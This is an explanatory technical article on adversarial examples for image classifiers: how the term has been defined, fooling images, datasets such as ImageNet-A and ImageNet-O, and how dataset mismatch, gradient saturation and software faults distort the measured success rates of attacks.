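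| Unmodified OOD image | OOD | No | The frog, which the network labels 2 |
| OOD adversarial example | OOD | Yes | The frog, slightly altered so that the network labels it 5 |
| Image synthesised from nothing | Noise or a blank image | Yes | A pattern of dots that the network labels 9 |

The remaining combination is an unaltered test digit. If the network misreads it, that is an ordinary error, and test accuracy already counts it.

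A synthesised image also starts out-of-distribution, since it begins as noise rather than a digit. The search can change its pixels by any amount, whereas the altered frog still looks like the original frog.

### What the original definitions require

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They describe adversarial examples as the result of imperceptibly small changes to a correctly classified image, after which the network no longer classifies it correctly. To find one, they look for the smallest change r to an image x that gives it a chosen label l:

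minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f(x) is the network's label for x. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weight to keep the change small.

Searching for a change that fools the classifier matters more than the size of the change. In one small digit network, changes found by such a search averaged 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) and made the network misclassify every training digit. With random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, the error rate was 0%.

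Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define the examples as dataset images with small but intentionally worst-case changes that lead to a confident wrong answer. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the success of the fast gradient sign method to the sum of many small effects. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε can shift a class's score by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.02 and ε equal to a quarter of the pixel range (0.25), the shift is about 3.9. On MNIST, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% on the errors.

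A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. In a 2018 lecture summary, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the change has to be imperceptible. Researchers limit the size of the change so that the original image's label is still correct for the altered image, and they don't have to ask people to label every attack image.

Goodfellow also writes that the field has no standard definition of "adversarial example", and prefers one that covers any input that an attacker intends to cause a mistake. One example is an unaltered phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph counts as adversarial because Goodfellow went looking for a strange setting that would fool the model.

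| Definition | Intent | Size of change | Correct label at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | A search for an error | Imperceptible | Required in the description, but not in the formula |
| Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy | A deliberate worst-case change | Small, possibly visible | Assumed in their description of the problem |
| Goodfellow | Meant to cause a mistake, even if it fails | No limit | Not required |

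### Three formal versions

The difference between the description and the formula in the first row matters for the frog because the formula works on any starting image, so it can find the closest image to the frog that the network labels 5. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) accordingly interprets Szegedy and colleagues as requiring only that the prediction change, even if the original prediction was wrong.

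*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three commonly used conditions. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and c the correct label.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x).
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos et al., 2018) points out that the prediction-change and error-region conditions coincide if the altered image looks the same to people and the classifier was right about the original. The classifier was wrong about the original frog image, so the two conditions do not coincide here.

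| Image | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7, altered, now labelled 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The frog, unaltered, labelled 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The frog, altered, still labelled 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The frog, altered, now labelled 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the ten labels is correct for the frog, so two of the three conditions hold whether or not the attacker alters the image. Only the prediction-change condition depends on whether the alteration had any effect.

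### Noise that a network labels as a digit

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy distinguish adversarial examples from the related problem of "rubbish class" examples, which are degenerate inputs that a person would put in none of the classes. Ideally, a classifier gives all classes nearly equal probabilities on such inputs.

To test this, they gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 samples of random Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10 classifiers 1,000. They counted an error whenever any class got a probability above 50%.

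| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, radial-basis-function network | 0% | No errors |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

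A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so these networks are piecewise linear, like ReLU networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute the errors to the way linear models give more extreme outputs farther from the data. Hein and colleagues later proved this effect for ReLU networks. The radial-basis-function network, whose outputs fade with distance, made no errors.

Nobody had optimised this noise, so it belongs in the same category as the unaltered frog. The false positives were spread very unevenly across the classes. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s, while the CIFAR-10 network classified 49.7% of its false positives as frogs and none as trucks.

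An attacker who wants a particular label has to do a little work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added one gradient step towards a chosen class to each noise image. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for trucks. An attacker who wanted an "airplane" label would therefore need about four attempts on average.

They also trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on digits. Noise modified by a gradient step still fooled it. Removing the errors on unoptimised images did not protect the network against optimised ones, which is a practical reason to distinguish the two.

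### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, built images from scratch for every class a network could predict. They used an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's outputs and keeps the best image found so far for each class. At every step, the search picks one of these images, makes random changes to it, runs the result through the network, and stores it for any class where it scores higher than the current best.

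The search represents images in two ways. The direct version changes individual pixels, starting from noise. The indirect version changes a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give symmetrical or repeating patterns.

For a LeNet with an error rate of 0.94% on digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, an ImageNet network, was harder to fool with individual pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was only 21.6%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, higher than the network's median of 60.3% on real ImageNet photographs.

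Gradient ascent also produced a mostly unrecognisable image that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. It started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's output for one class.

The patterns were related to their labels. An image labelled "baseball" had red stitching on white, and one labelled "starfish" had orange on the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the search only has to produce the features that distinguish a class, not the whole object. The same weakness can lead a classifier to label a dog with a boxy outline as a truck.

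If networks learn similar distinguishing features, an image that fools one should often fool another. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the patterns.

| Second network | Same label as the first network | Same label, and both above 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same design, different random start | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet, same design, different random start | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet, different design (AlexNet and GoogLeNet) | 17.3–20.7% | Not reported |

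With 1,000 classes, agreement of 17% is far above chance, but most images got a different label from a network with a different design. When the search used the average of three networks, it still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images in an extra class, retrained the network and searched for new fooling images. On MNIST, they repeated this until they had fourteen retrained networks. Twelve of these networks classified the new fooling images with a median confidence above 97%. The median for the last network was 99.15%, although a quarter of its training images were fooling images.

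On ImageNet, retraining a network once with an extra class for images generated to fool it cut its median confidence on new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. This worked only when the extra class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the generated patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar pattern generator into the extra class. It had apparently learned the generator's style rather than what makes an image unrecognisable, so the retraining probably wouldn't help much with a photograph from another dataset.

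### Photographs chosen because networks fail on them

The phrase "natural adversarial examples" seems to count unaltered photographs as adversarial. It comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced two sets of such photographs. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, so each has a correct label. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images of things outside those 1,000 classes, so it resembles the frog's case.

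Researchers built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs of each class and running them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They discarded a photograph if either version got any of ten crops right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, 8,925 of 81,413 images remained. Limiting how often each misclassification could occur reduced these to 1,452, and people then picked 80 clear ones. For ImageNet-O, the researchers kept photographs that ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and again selected from them by hand.

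Nobody optimised any pixels, but somebody did search for failures. The search was limited to photographs that already existed.

This selection makes the two sets very different from a random sample. Suppose a network gives over 90% confidence to 2% of 100,000 unfamiliar photographs. Keeping only those yields a set of 2,000 images. A network that is this confident about only 0.2% of photographs would yield a set of the same size from a million. The set therefore shows that such images exist, but not how common they are.

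The failures extend beyond a single network, however. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with at least 90% for ordinary networks on normal images of the same classes. They estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Adversarial training, which makes networks more resistant to altered images, lowered accuracy slightly to 1.68%, so that resistance evidently doesn't carry over to hard photographs.

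Even so, using ResNet-50 to select the images affected the results. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 networks on ImageNet-O and found that ResNet-50 did worst. They call the set strongly biased. They instead build a separate test for each network. They rank unfamiliar classes by the network's average confidence on 150 images per class, then test on 50 others, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky photograph. Every network's detection fell to near chance on its own hardest classes.

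### How recent networks do

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports 50.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A for a version of CLIP. Ordinary further training on ImageNet raised the model's accuracy on standard images from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A to 36.6%. Its accuracy on adversarially perturbed images from either set was 0% both before and after this training. CLIP is an older model, so these are not the best results possible today.

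*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared eight networks, including much newer ones, on ImageNet-O. It also introduced a set of 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that the original labellers had called an electric ray. The table gives false-positive rates for three of the networks at the usual 95% threshold.

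| Network | AUROC, ImageNet-O | False-positive rate, ImageNet-O | False-positive rate, mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 92.6% | 30.6% | 64.4% |
| EVA02-L | 95.8% | 18.0% | 65.0% |

These figures are best cases, because each uses whichever of 21 detection scores worked best for that network and dataset. EVA02-L was also trained on labelled images from the larger ImageNet collection from which Hendrycks and colleagues drew ImageNet-O. They had warned that such training would make the test too easy. DINOv3-7B is a fairer comparison because it learned from unlabelled images and then from labelled images of only the 1,000 standard classes.

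The last column shows that photographs nobody selected to fool a network can be harder than ones selected that way. EVA02-L accepted 65% of the mislabelled images but only 18% of ImageNet-O. Images that closely resemble a known class seem to stay difficult for longer than images chosen because they fooled ResNet-50.

Some confident labels on ImageNet-O images are correct. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found that test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images often contain objects from the known classes, so detectors lose points for recognising them. Selecting for high confidence favours such images. Of a sample of 400 ImageNet-O images, 309 remained after cleaning. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that EVA02-L's false-positive rate was 12.3% on those 309, down from 18.0% on the full set.

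### The case for a broad definition

For security, it matters little how an attacker found an image that fools the classifier. Goodfellow points out that an attacker can look for a single mistake and use it repeatedly. Good average performance therefore doesn't protect a classifier. For example, the digit network that Hein and colleagues trained separated grey photographs from digits almost perfectly but still confidently labelled one photograph a 2.

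Goodfellow describes small-perturbation tests as tools for basic research that don't model real attacks, and reports that defences built for these tests fail against other kinds of change. A definition that covers only small changes to correctly classified images would leave out much of what a real attacker might try.

### The case for a narrow one

The altered 7 is informative because the network classified it correctly before the attack. The digit is still a 7 and only the attacker's change is new, so that change caused the error. The frog's label was wrong before the attack and is still wrong afterwards, so the attack shows nothing if success only means that the network was wrong.

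The broad definition also depends on intent, which can't be seen in the image. The same frog image counts as adversarial if an attacker submits it but not if a user uploads it by accident, even though the network's output is identical. Researchers who run a whole dataset through a network have not picked out images that fool it, so calling every resulting error adversarial would suggest that the errors took effort to cause.

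Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake. Goodfellow notes that a classifier may be allowed to refuse an input, in which case refusing is the correct response to the frog. If the network gives the frog 60% confidence and rejects anything below 99%, an alteration that raises the confidence to 99.9% turns a correct refusal into an error, as with the 7.

Even when a classifier must always give a label, an altered image of a frog can show that the attacker controls which wrong label the image gets. That control matters in Goodfellow's example of face recognition at a secure building, where an intruder has to be mistaken for a particular person with access. Unaltered images don't give an attacker this control. The maxout digit network might never have labeled plain noise as an 8, however much of it an attacker had sent.

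## How does a dataset mismatch distort the measured success of an attack?

Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack by its success rate. When a classifier runs on images from a dataset it was not trained on, this rate can be high before anyone alters an image, or close to zero because the attack has stopped working. The outcome depends on how the researchers define success and which label they treat as correct.

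### Five ways to count success

Let x be an original image and x′ its attacked version, which stays within the perturbation budget (the largest change the attack may make). Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives x, y the label recorded in the dataset, and t a label the attacker has chosen.

| Measure | What it counts | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success | Share of all images where f(x′) ≠ y | y is right for x′ |
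| Success among initially correct images | Among images where f(x) = y, the share where f(x′) ≠ y | y is right for x and x′ |
| Label-change rate | Share of all images where f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Nothing about y, but a change is a new error only if f(x) was right |
| Target success rate | Share of all images where f(x′) = t | t is wrong for x′ |
| Robust accuracy | Share of all images whose label stays y under every allowed change | y is right for x and every allowed x′ |

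Papers use these names inconsistently. The formula for attack success rate in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of images the classifier mislabels after the attack by the total number of images, including those it mislabelled before the attack. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses the same name but counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. "Fooling rate" often means the label-change rate, but *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar images, uses it for success among initially correct images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) confirm that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original image correctly.

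Counting images that the classifier already mislabels inflates an attack's success rate even without a dataset mismatch. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 that labelled 76% of them correctly. If every image counts, an attack succeeds on the other 240 without changing them. The paper excluded those images because they give no information about the attack.

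Suppose a classifier has accuracy a on unaltered images, and an attack succeeds on a share s of the images it labels correctly. If the attack never corrects an existing error, then

untargeted success = (1 − a) + a · s.

If a classifier labels 95% of images correctly before the attack (a) and the attack changes 40% of those correct labels (s), untargeted success is 43%. If a is 10% and s is still 40%, untargeted success is 94%, even though the attack is no better at changing correct labels.

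A dataset mismatch also lowers robust accuracy, because it lowers the classifier's accuracy before any attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot robust accuracy against the size of the allowed change. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy, where that size is zero, and cannot rise above it, because an attack is always allowed to leave the image alone. If a classifier matches 10% of the recorded labels at the start, its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%, however weak the attack.

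Every measure that uses the true label y also assumes that the attack doesn't change that label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) state this assumption explicitly in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models whose internals are hidden, and say that the papers they surveyed share it. When a photograph classifier is given a digit, there is a problem even before the attack, because y isn't one of the classifier's labels.

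### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 of each. The evaluation script compares only class numbers, so it scores a 3 as correct if the classifier assigns it to class 3, which is "cat". The classifier assigns 600 of the digits to class 8, "ship". The predicted class number matches the digit by chance on 100 of the 1,000 images.

An attack then changes the predicted labels of 300 images. It removes 30 of the accidental matches, creates 30 new ones, and replaces one wrong label with another on the other 240.

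| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success | 90% | 90% |
| Success among initially "correct" images | 0% | 30% |
| Label-change rate | 0% | 30% |
| Target success for class 8 | 60% | 30–90%, depending on the new labels |
| Matching labels, reported as robust accuracy | 10% | 10% |

The classifier's accuracy was already 10% before the attack, so an attack that did nothing would give the same result. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the attack fools the classifier 90% of the time and leaves it with a robust accuracy of 10%.

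Since the attacker may leave an image alone, the 30 digits that the attack turned into matches should still count as successes, because the originals did not match. Counting them raises untargeted success by three points to 93% and lowers robust accuracy to 7%. The change comes entirely from which version of each image the software keeps. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that four widely used attack libraries return the last image an attack produces, even when an earlier one had fooled the network.

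Testing only images that were classified correctly before the attack normally excludes errors the attack didn't cause. Here it keeps 100 images whose predicted labels were counted as correct only by coincidence. The attack changed the labels of 30% of these images and 30% of all images, as expected if the matches are arbitrary. With proper scoring, no digit has a correct label, so the success rate has a denominator of zero and is undefined.

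The baseline for target success depends on the chosen class: it is 60% for "ship" and could be 0% for "frog". If an attack aimed at "ship" raised the number of digits classified as "ship" from 600 to 700 without losing any of the original 600, the reported target success would be 70%. But the attack would have changed 100 of the 400 digits not already classified as "ship", or 25%. Choosing a random target for each image, other than its recorded label, gives an average baseline of 10%, because each of the 900 digits whose classification doesn't match its recorded label has a one-in-nine chance of already being classified as the target. The baseline is zero only if the target always differs from the classifier's current label.

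The 60% figure is hypothetical, but such concentration does occur. The CIFAR-10 network that Sehwag and colleagues tested gave one class an average probability of 62% on unaltered digits.

### When a failed attack looks like robustness

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. If the classifier is extremely confident, this gradient can vanish, and an attack that relies on it stops working. The reason lies in the formula for cross-entropy loss. Write zₖ for the logit of class k and pₖ for its softmax output. The loss for label y is

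L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to zₖ gives exp(zₖ) divided by the total, which is pₖ. The term −z_y contributes −1 for class y and nothing for the others. The gradient with respect to the image x is therefore

(p_y − 1) · ∂z_y/∂x + Σ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂x,

where the sum runs over all classes except y. When p_y is close to 1, p_y − 1 is close to 0, and so is every other pₖ. The logits may still respond strongly to the pixels, but the formula multiplies each response by almost nothing.

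If the top logit exceeds nine equal ones by 5, p_y − 1 is about −0.06, which is small but usable. With a lead of 20, it is about −0.00000002, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to 1, so the coefficient for the top class becomes exactly zero. The other nine coefficients remain nonzero until the lead reaches about 104, when they also round to zero.

An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient barely changes the image in this situation. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's sign, so in principle a tiny gradient is enough. With a lead of 20, though, the calculation no longer includes the part that would lower the top logit, so the step may point in a poor direction. Once every coefficient is zero, the sign is also zero and the method returns the original image.

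Pintor and colleagues measured the effect on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network so that its last layer saturates. On 100 test images, the original attack left a robust accuracy of 95%, and a more elaborate attack using cross-entropy left 99%. Two attacks that worked directly with the logits left 0% and 1%, which showed that the network was easy to fool despite the earlier results.

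The usual remedy is a loss such as the difference between two logits, whose gradient does not shrink as the lead grows. However, some logit-based losses can saturate too. Pintor and colleagues also tested a detector based on radial-basis functions, which gives low scores to every class when an input is far from the training data. When those scores were nearly identical, a logit-based loss that divides by a difference between scores saturated, and the attack left a robust accuracy of 20%, compared with 2% for cross-entropy. A researcher who attacks unfamiliar images may therefore meet either problem, depending on whether the model is very confident about them or gives every class a similarly low score.

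Saturation also occurs with familiar images. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, it was far more common among ordinary MNIST digits than among Omniglot characters.

With mismatched images, the result also depends on which label the attack tries to move away from. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier labels a handwritten 3 "ship" with near certainty, while the dataset records it as class 3, which is "cat" in CIFAR-10. If the attack uses the recorded label, the coefficient is about −1 for "cat" and about +1 for "ship". The gradient is large, but following it raises the score for "ship" and lowers the score for "cat". The attack uses its whole budget to reinforce the label the image already had, and the script counts a success because that label isn't "cat". If the attack instead tries to move away from "ship", the coefficients almost vanish and the label probably stays the same. The label-change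 rate is then close to zero, which makes the classifier look robust.

An attack with no limit on how much it may change an image can reveal the fault. Carlini and colleagues note that such an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. On the distilled network, Pintor and colleagues found that even the unlimited attack failed on all ten images they tested. For mismatched images, this test should count how often the attack changes the classifier's label, because untargeted success is already 90% before the attack and can't rise much.

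### Faults in the software that resemble a mismatch

Low accuracy on unaltered images can mean that they come from the wrong dataset, but it can also result from loading the wrong trained weights, numbering the classes differently than in training, or preparing the pixels in a way not used in training.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how far accuracy falls when only the form of the images changes. They treated each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. They swapped the coarse and fine patterns in one variant, and in others kept only the coarse patterns or removed the coarsest. Each image kept its original label.

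| Training images | Test images | Accuracy on the training variant | Accuracy on the other variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, swapped | 89–93% | 10–11% |
| CIFAR-10, swapped | CIFAR-10 | 87–91% | 10–11% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, coarse only | 89–93% | 27–61% |
| CIFAR-10, coarse only | CIFAR-10 | 85–89% | 85–90% |
| MNIST | MNIST, coarsest removed | 99–100% | 16–44% |
| MNIST, coarsest removed | MNIST | 99% | 88–96% |
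| ImageNet | ImageNet, swapped | 72–76% | 0.1–0.3% |

Networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 performed at chance on the swapped version, so an untargeted attack on those images would start with a success rate of about 90%, as in the invented example. But these errors are real failures of recognition, because a swapped photograph of a cat still has a correct label on the list, while a handwritten 3 has none on a list of animals and vehicles.

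The loss of accuracy also depends on which kind of image the network was trained on. Networks trained on ordinary photographs lost a great deal of accuracy on coarse images, while networks trained on coarse images lost none on ordinary photographs. DenseNet-121 was the most accurate of the three designs on ordinary CIFAR-10, at 93.0%, but the least accurate on the coarse images, at 27.5%. VGG-19 scored 89.4% and 61.4% on the same two sets. On the coarse images, an attack would therefore start with a "success" rate of 72.5% against DenseNet-121 and 38.6% against VGG-19 before it changed any image, which would make DenseNet-121 look much easier to attack.

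Loading the wrong checkpoint, the file of weights saved at some point in training, can cause the same confusion even if it comes from the right network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of coarse-only and fine-only CIFAR-10 images, and it labelled 57.3% of the fine-only test images correctly. After 30 more passes through the coarse images alone, its accuracy fell to 10.0% on the fine images but rose from 86.6% to 87.8% on the coarse ones. Someone who loaded the later checkpoint by mistake and tested it only on coarse images would not notice the error.

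If the evaluation script numbers the classes in a different order, the network still recognizes the images but its predictions are scored incorrectly. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network is right 95% of the time and the script shifts every class number by one. An image now counts as correct only if the network misclassifies it as the class that matches the shifted number, so measured accuracy is at most 5%. Random guessing would achieve 10%, so a result this low suggests a problem with the numbering rather than the network.

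A mismatch in pixel scale can make an attack's measured success too high or too low. If a network expects values from 0 to 1 and receives values from 0 to 255, every input is 255 times too large. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this turns a logit lead of 0.5 into one of 127.5, which is enough to make the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The scale also changes what the attack's limit means. A limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a change of eight brightness levels on the scale from 0 to 1, but only about 3% of one level on the scale from 0 to 255, a change that would be lost if the image were saved as whole numbers.

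Networks from the same software library may use different scales for pixel values. In *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021), pixel values span a range of 2 for InceptionV3 and 255 for ResNet50 and VGG19. A change of 0.1 is therefore 5% of the range for InceptionV3 and 0.04% for the other two.

Some networks expect the colour channels in the order red, green, blue, and others expect blue first. Testing with grey digits would not reveal that the order is wrong, because a grey digit has the same values in all three channels and swapping red and blue before normalisation changes nothing. The error would show only on colour photographs.

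Resizing and cropping also affect the result. According to *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), researchers often fed attacked images into the target network without the preparation it normally applies. This changed the measured performance of the attacks.

### Attacks built on another model

An attacker who can't inspect a network may build the attack on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the target. If the surrogate was trained on different data from the target, the mismatch is between the two models, and the test images can still resemble the target's training data.

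The two kinds of mismatch tend to distort measured success in opposite directions. If the test images are unfamiliar to the target, it mislabels many of them before the attack, and these errors count as untargeted successes. With a poor surrogate, the target labels the unaltered images correctly and the attack often fails, so the target may look more robust than it is. Suya and colleagues write that attacks using a surrogate depend on how similar it is to the target, at least near the relevant decision boundaries. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise starting with a surrogate as close to the target as possible and trained on the same data.

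In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors to tell real faces from fakes in the FaceForensics++ dataset. They then attacked images from that dataset and from a second one, Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method. None of the three attacks could change a pixel by more than 9/255. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps within that limit. Another, FPBA, was designed for deepfake detectors. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

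| Attack | Familiar dataset, built on the same detector | Familiar dataset, built on another detector | Unfamiliar dataset, built on the same detector | Unfamiliar dataset, built on another detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 89.8% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 59.9% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 71.7% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 49.2% |

The surrogates and targets in Serrano and colleagues' experiment were all trained on FaceForensics++, so only the test images were unfamiliar. The success rates of around 50% therefore do not fully support their conclusion that an attacker can do serious damage without access to the defender's kind of data.

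Serrano and colleagues also don't report the error rate on unaltered images or say whether the success rate excludes images that the detector had already misclassified, so it is unclear how many of the errors existed before the attack. On a task with two equally common classes, guessing alone gives an error rate of 50%.

They do report an AUROC for separating fake faces from real ones. It fell from 95.4% on the familiar dataset to 79.8% on the unfamiliar one. If the scores for real and fake faces followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 79.8% would mean an error rate of about 28% at the best threshold. The threshold that suited the familiar dataset could produce more errors. If the classifier mislabeled 28% of the images before the attack and all of them counted as successes, PGD would have changed only about half of the correct labels, and FPBA about a quarter.

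One pattern in the table fits this explanation. On the unfamiliar dataset, all three attacks succeeded slightly more often when built on another detector than when built on the detector under attack. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a warning sign, since knowing the target exactly should help. Errors the detector already made without an attack would add equally to both success rates and could hide the difference. They would not explain why PGD, with full access to the detector, succeeded on 99.6% of the familiar images but only 65.1% of the unfamiliar ones. Saturated gradients are one possible reason, but the study doesn't test for them.

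The missing error rate also makes the results for adversarial training harder to interpret. Training on images altered by the fast gradient sign method raised the average success rate on the unfamiliar dataset from 53.0% to 66.1%, which Serrano and colleagues take as a sign that the defence can increase vulnerability. But the AUROC on unaltered images also improved, from 79.8% to 82.5%. Unlike the AUROC, the success rate depends on a threshold, so it may have risen only because the detectors' scores shifted across that threshold.

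### Percentages from different sets of images

Even with the right dataset, two success rates are comparable only if they come from the same images. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) gives an example from DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. DEEPSEC's tests of a defended network used only attacked images that had already fooled an undefended one, so different attacks were scored on different sets of images. One attack had a success rate of 39% on 134 images, while a stronger, repeated version of it had 16.3% on 1,000. The stronger attack had the lower rate even though it fooled the defended network with about 163 images, compared with about 52 for the weaker one.

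Carlini also ran the platform's fast gradient sign method 16 times. Its success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. Cinà and colleagues found a similar gap between libraries. On their measure of how close an attack comes to the best known result, the same attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

The choice of images can change an attack's measured success rate even if the classifier labels all of them correctly. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. They built attacks on each network and tested them on the others. Then they drew 10,000 random sets of 1,000 photographs and compared the success rates. For the same pair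 of networks, the highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether labels would change without an attack by adding random noise or changing the contrast, within the same limit of 38/255 per pixel as the attacks. At least one network changed its label for 9,615 photographs, about half. Gaussian noise alone changed 36% of SqueezeNet's labels, while PGD attacks built on AlexNet changed 48%, so much of the apparent success on SqueezeNet could reflect how easily its labels change. For ResNet-50, the figures were 6% for noise and 13% for the attacks.

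The photographs whose labels were easiest to change tended to be those where the second-highest probability was close to the highest. Classifiers are often less confident on images from another dataset, so the labels of those images may also be easier to change. Ozbulak and colleagues tested only familiar photographs. But if the pattern holds more widely, a higher label-change rate on digits than on photographs wouldn't mean that the attack works better on digits.

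A changed label can also be a minor error. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021), about 71% of the attacks that carried over to another network produced one of the five labels most likely for the original photograph. About 85% of those that started from a picture of a dog or another canine produced a different canine label. Researchers can separate minor errors from serious ones for ImageNet photographs, but not for a handwritten 7, because "truck" is no closer to the truth than "frog".

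There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a published attack evaluation going wrong because someone ran a classifier on the wrong dataset. The closest case may be *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, which could not calculate some success rates for attacks carried over to another network because no image had been both correctly labelled at first and successfully attacked. The paper also found that the attacks which carried over best made almost the largest changes the pixel range allowed. It suggests that the resulting images may no longer belong to the original kind of data, in which case the attack itself created a mismatch.

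A very large budget lets an attack change an image so much that the recorded label no longer describes it. DEEPSEC allowed changes of up to 0.6 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini points out that a change of 0.5 can turn any image into solid grey, and that 0.6 is enough to then produce a faint version of a different image.

### Checks before believing a success rate

Five easy checks, done in this order, would catch most of these problems. Carlini and colleagues recommend several of them for testing defences, but warn against following any checklist without considering the particular case.

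1. **Clean accuracy.** Measure accuracy on the unaltered images and compare it with the published figure for the same network. On 1,000 digits with meaningless class numbers, it will usually be between 8% and 12%. A value near chance means that neither untargeted success nor robust accuracy can be interpreted. A value well below chance suggests that the class numbers are out of order.

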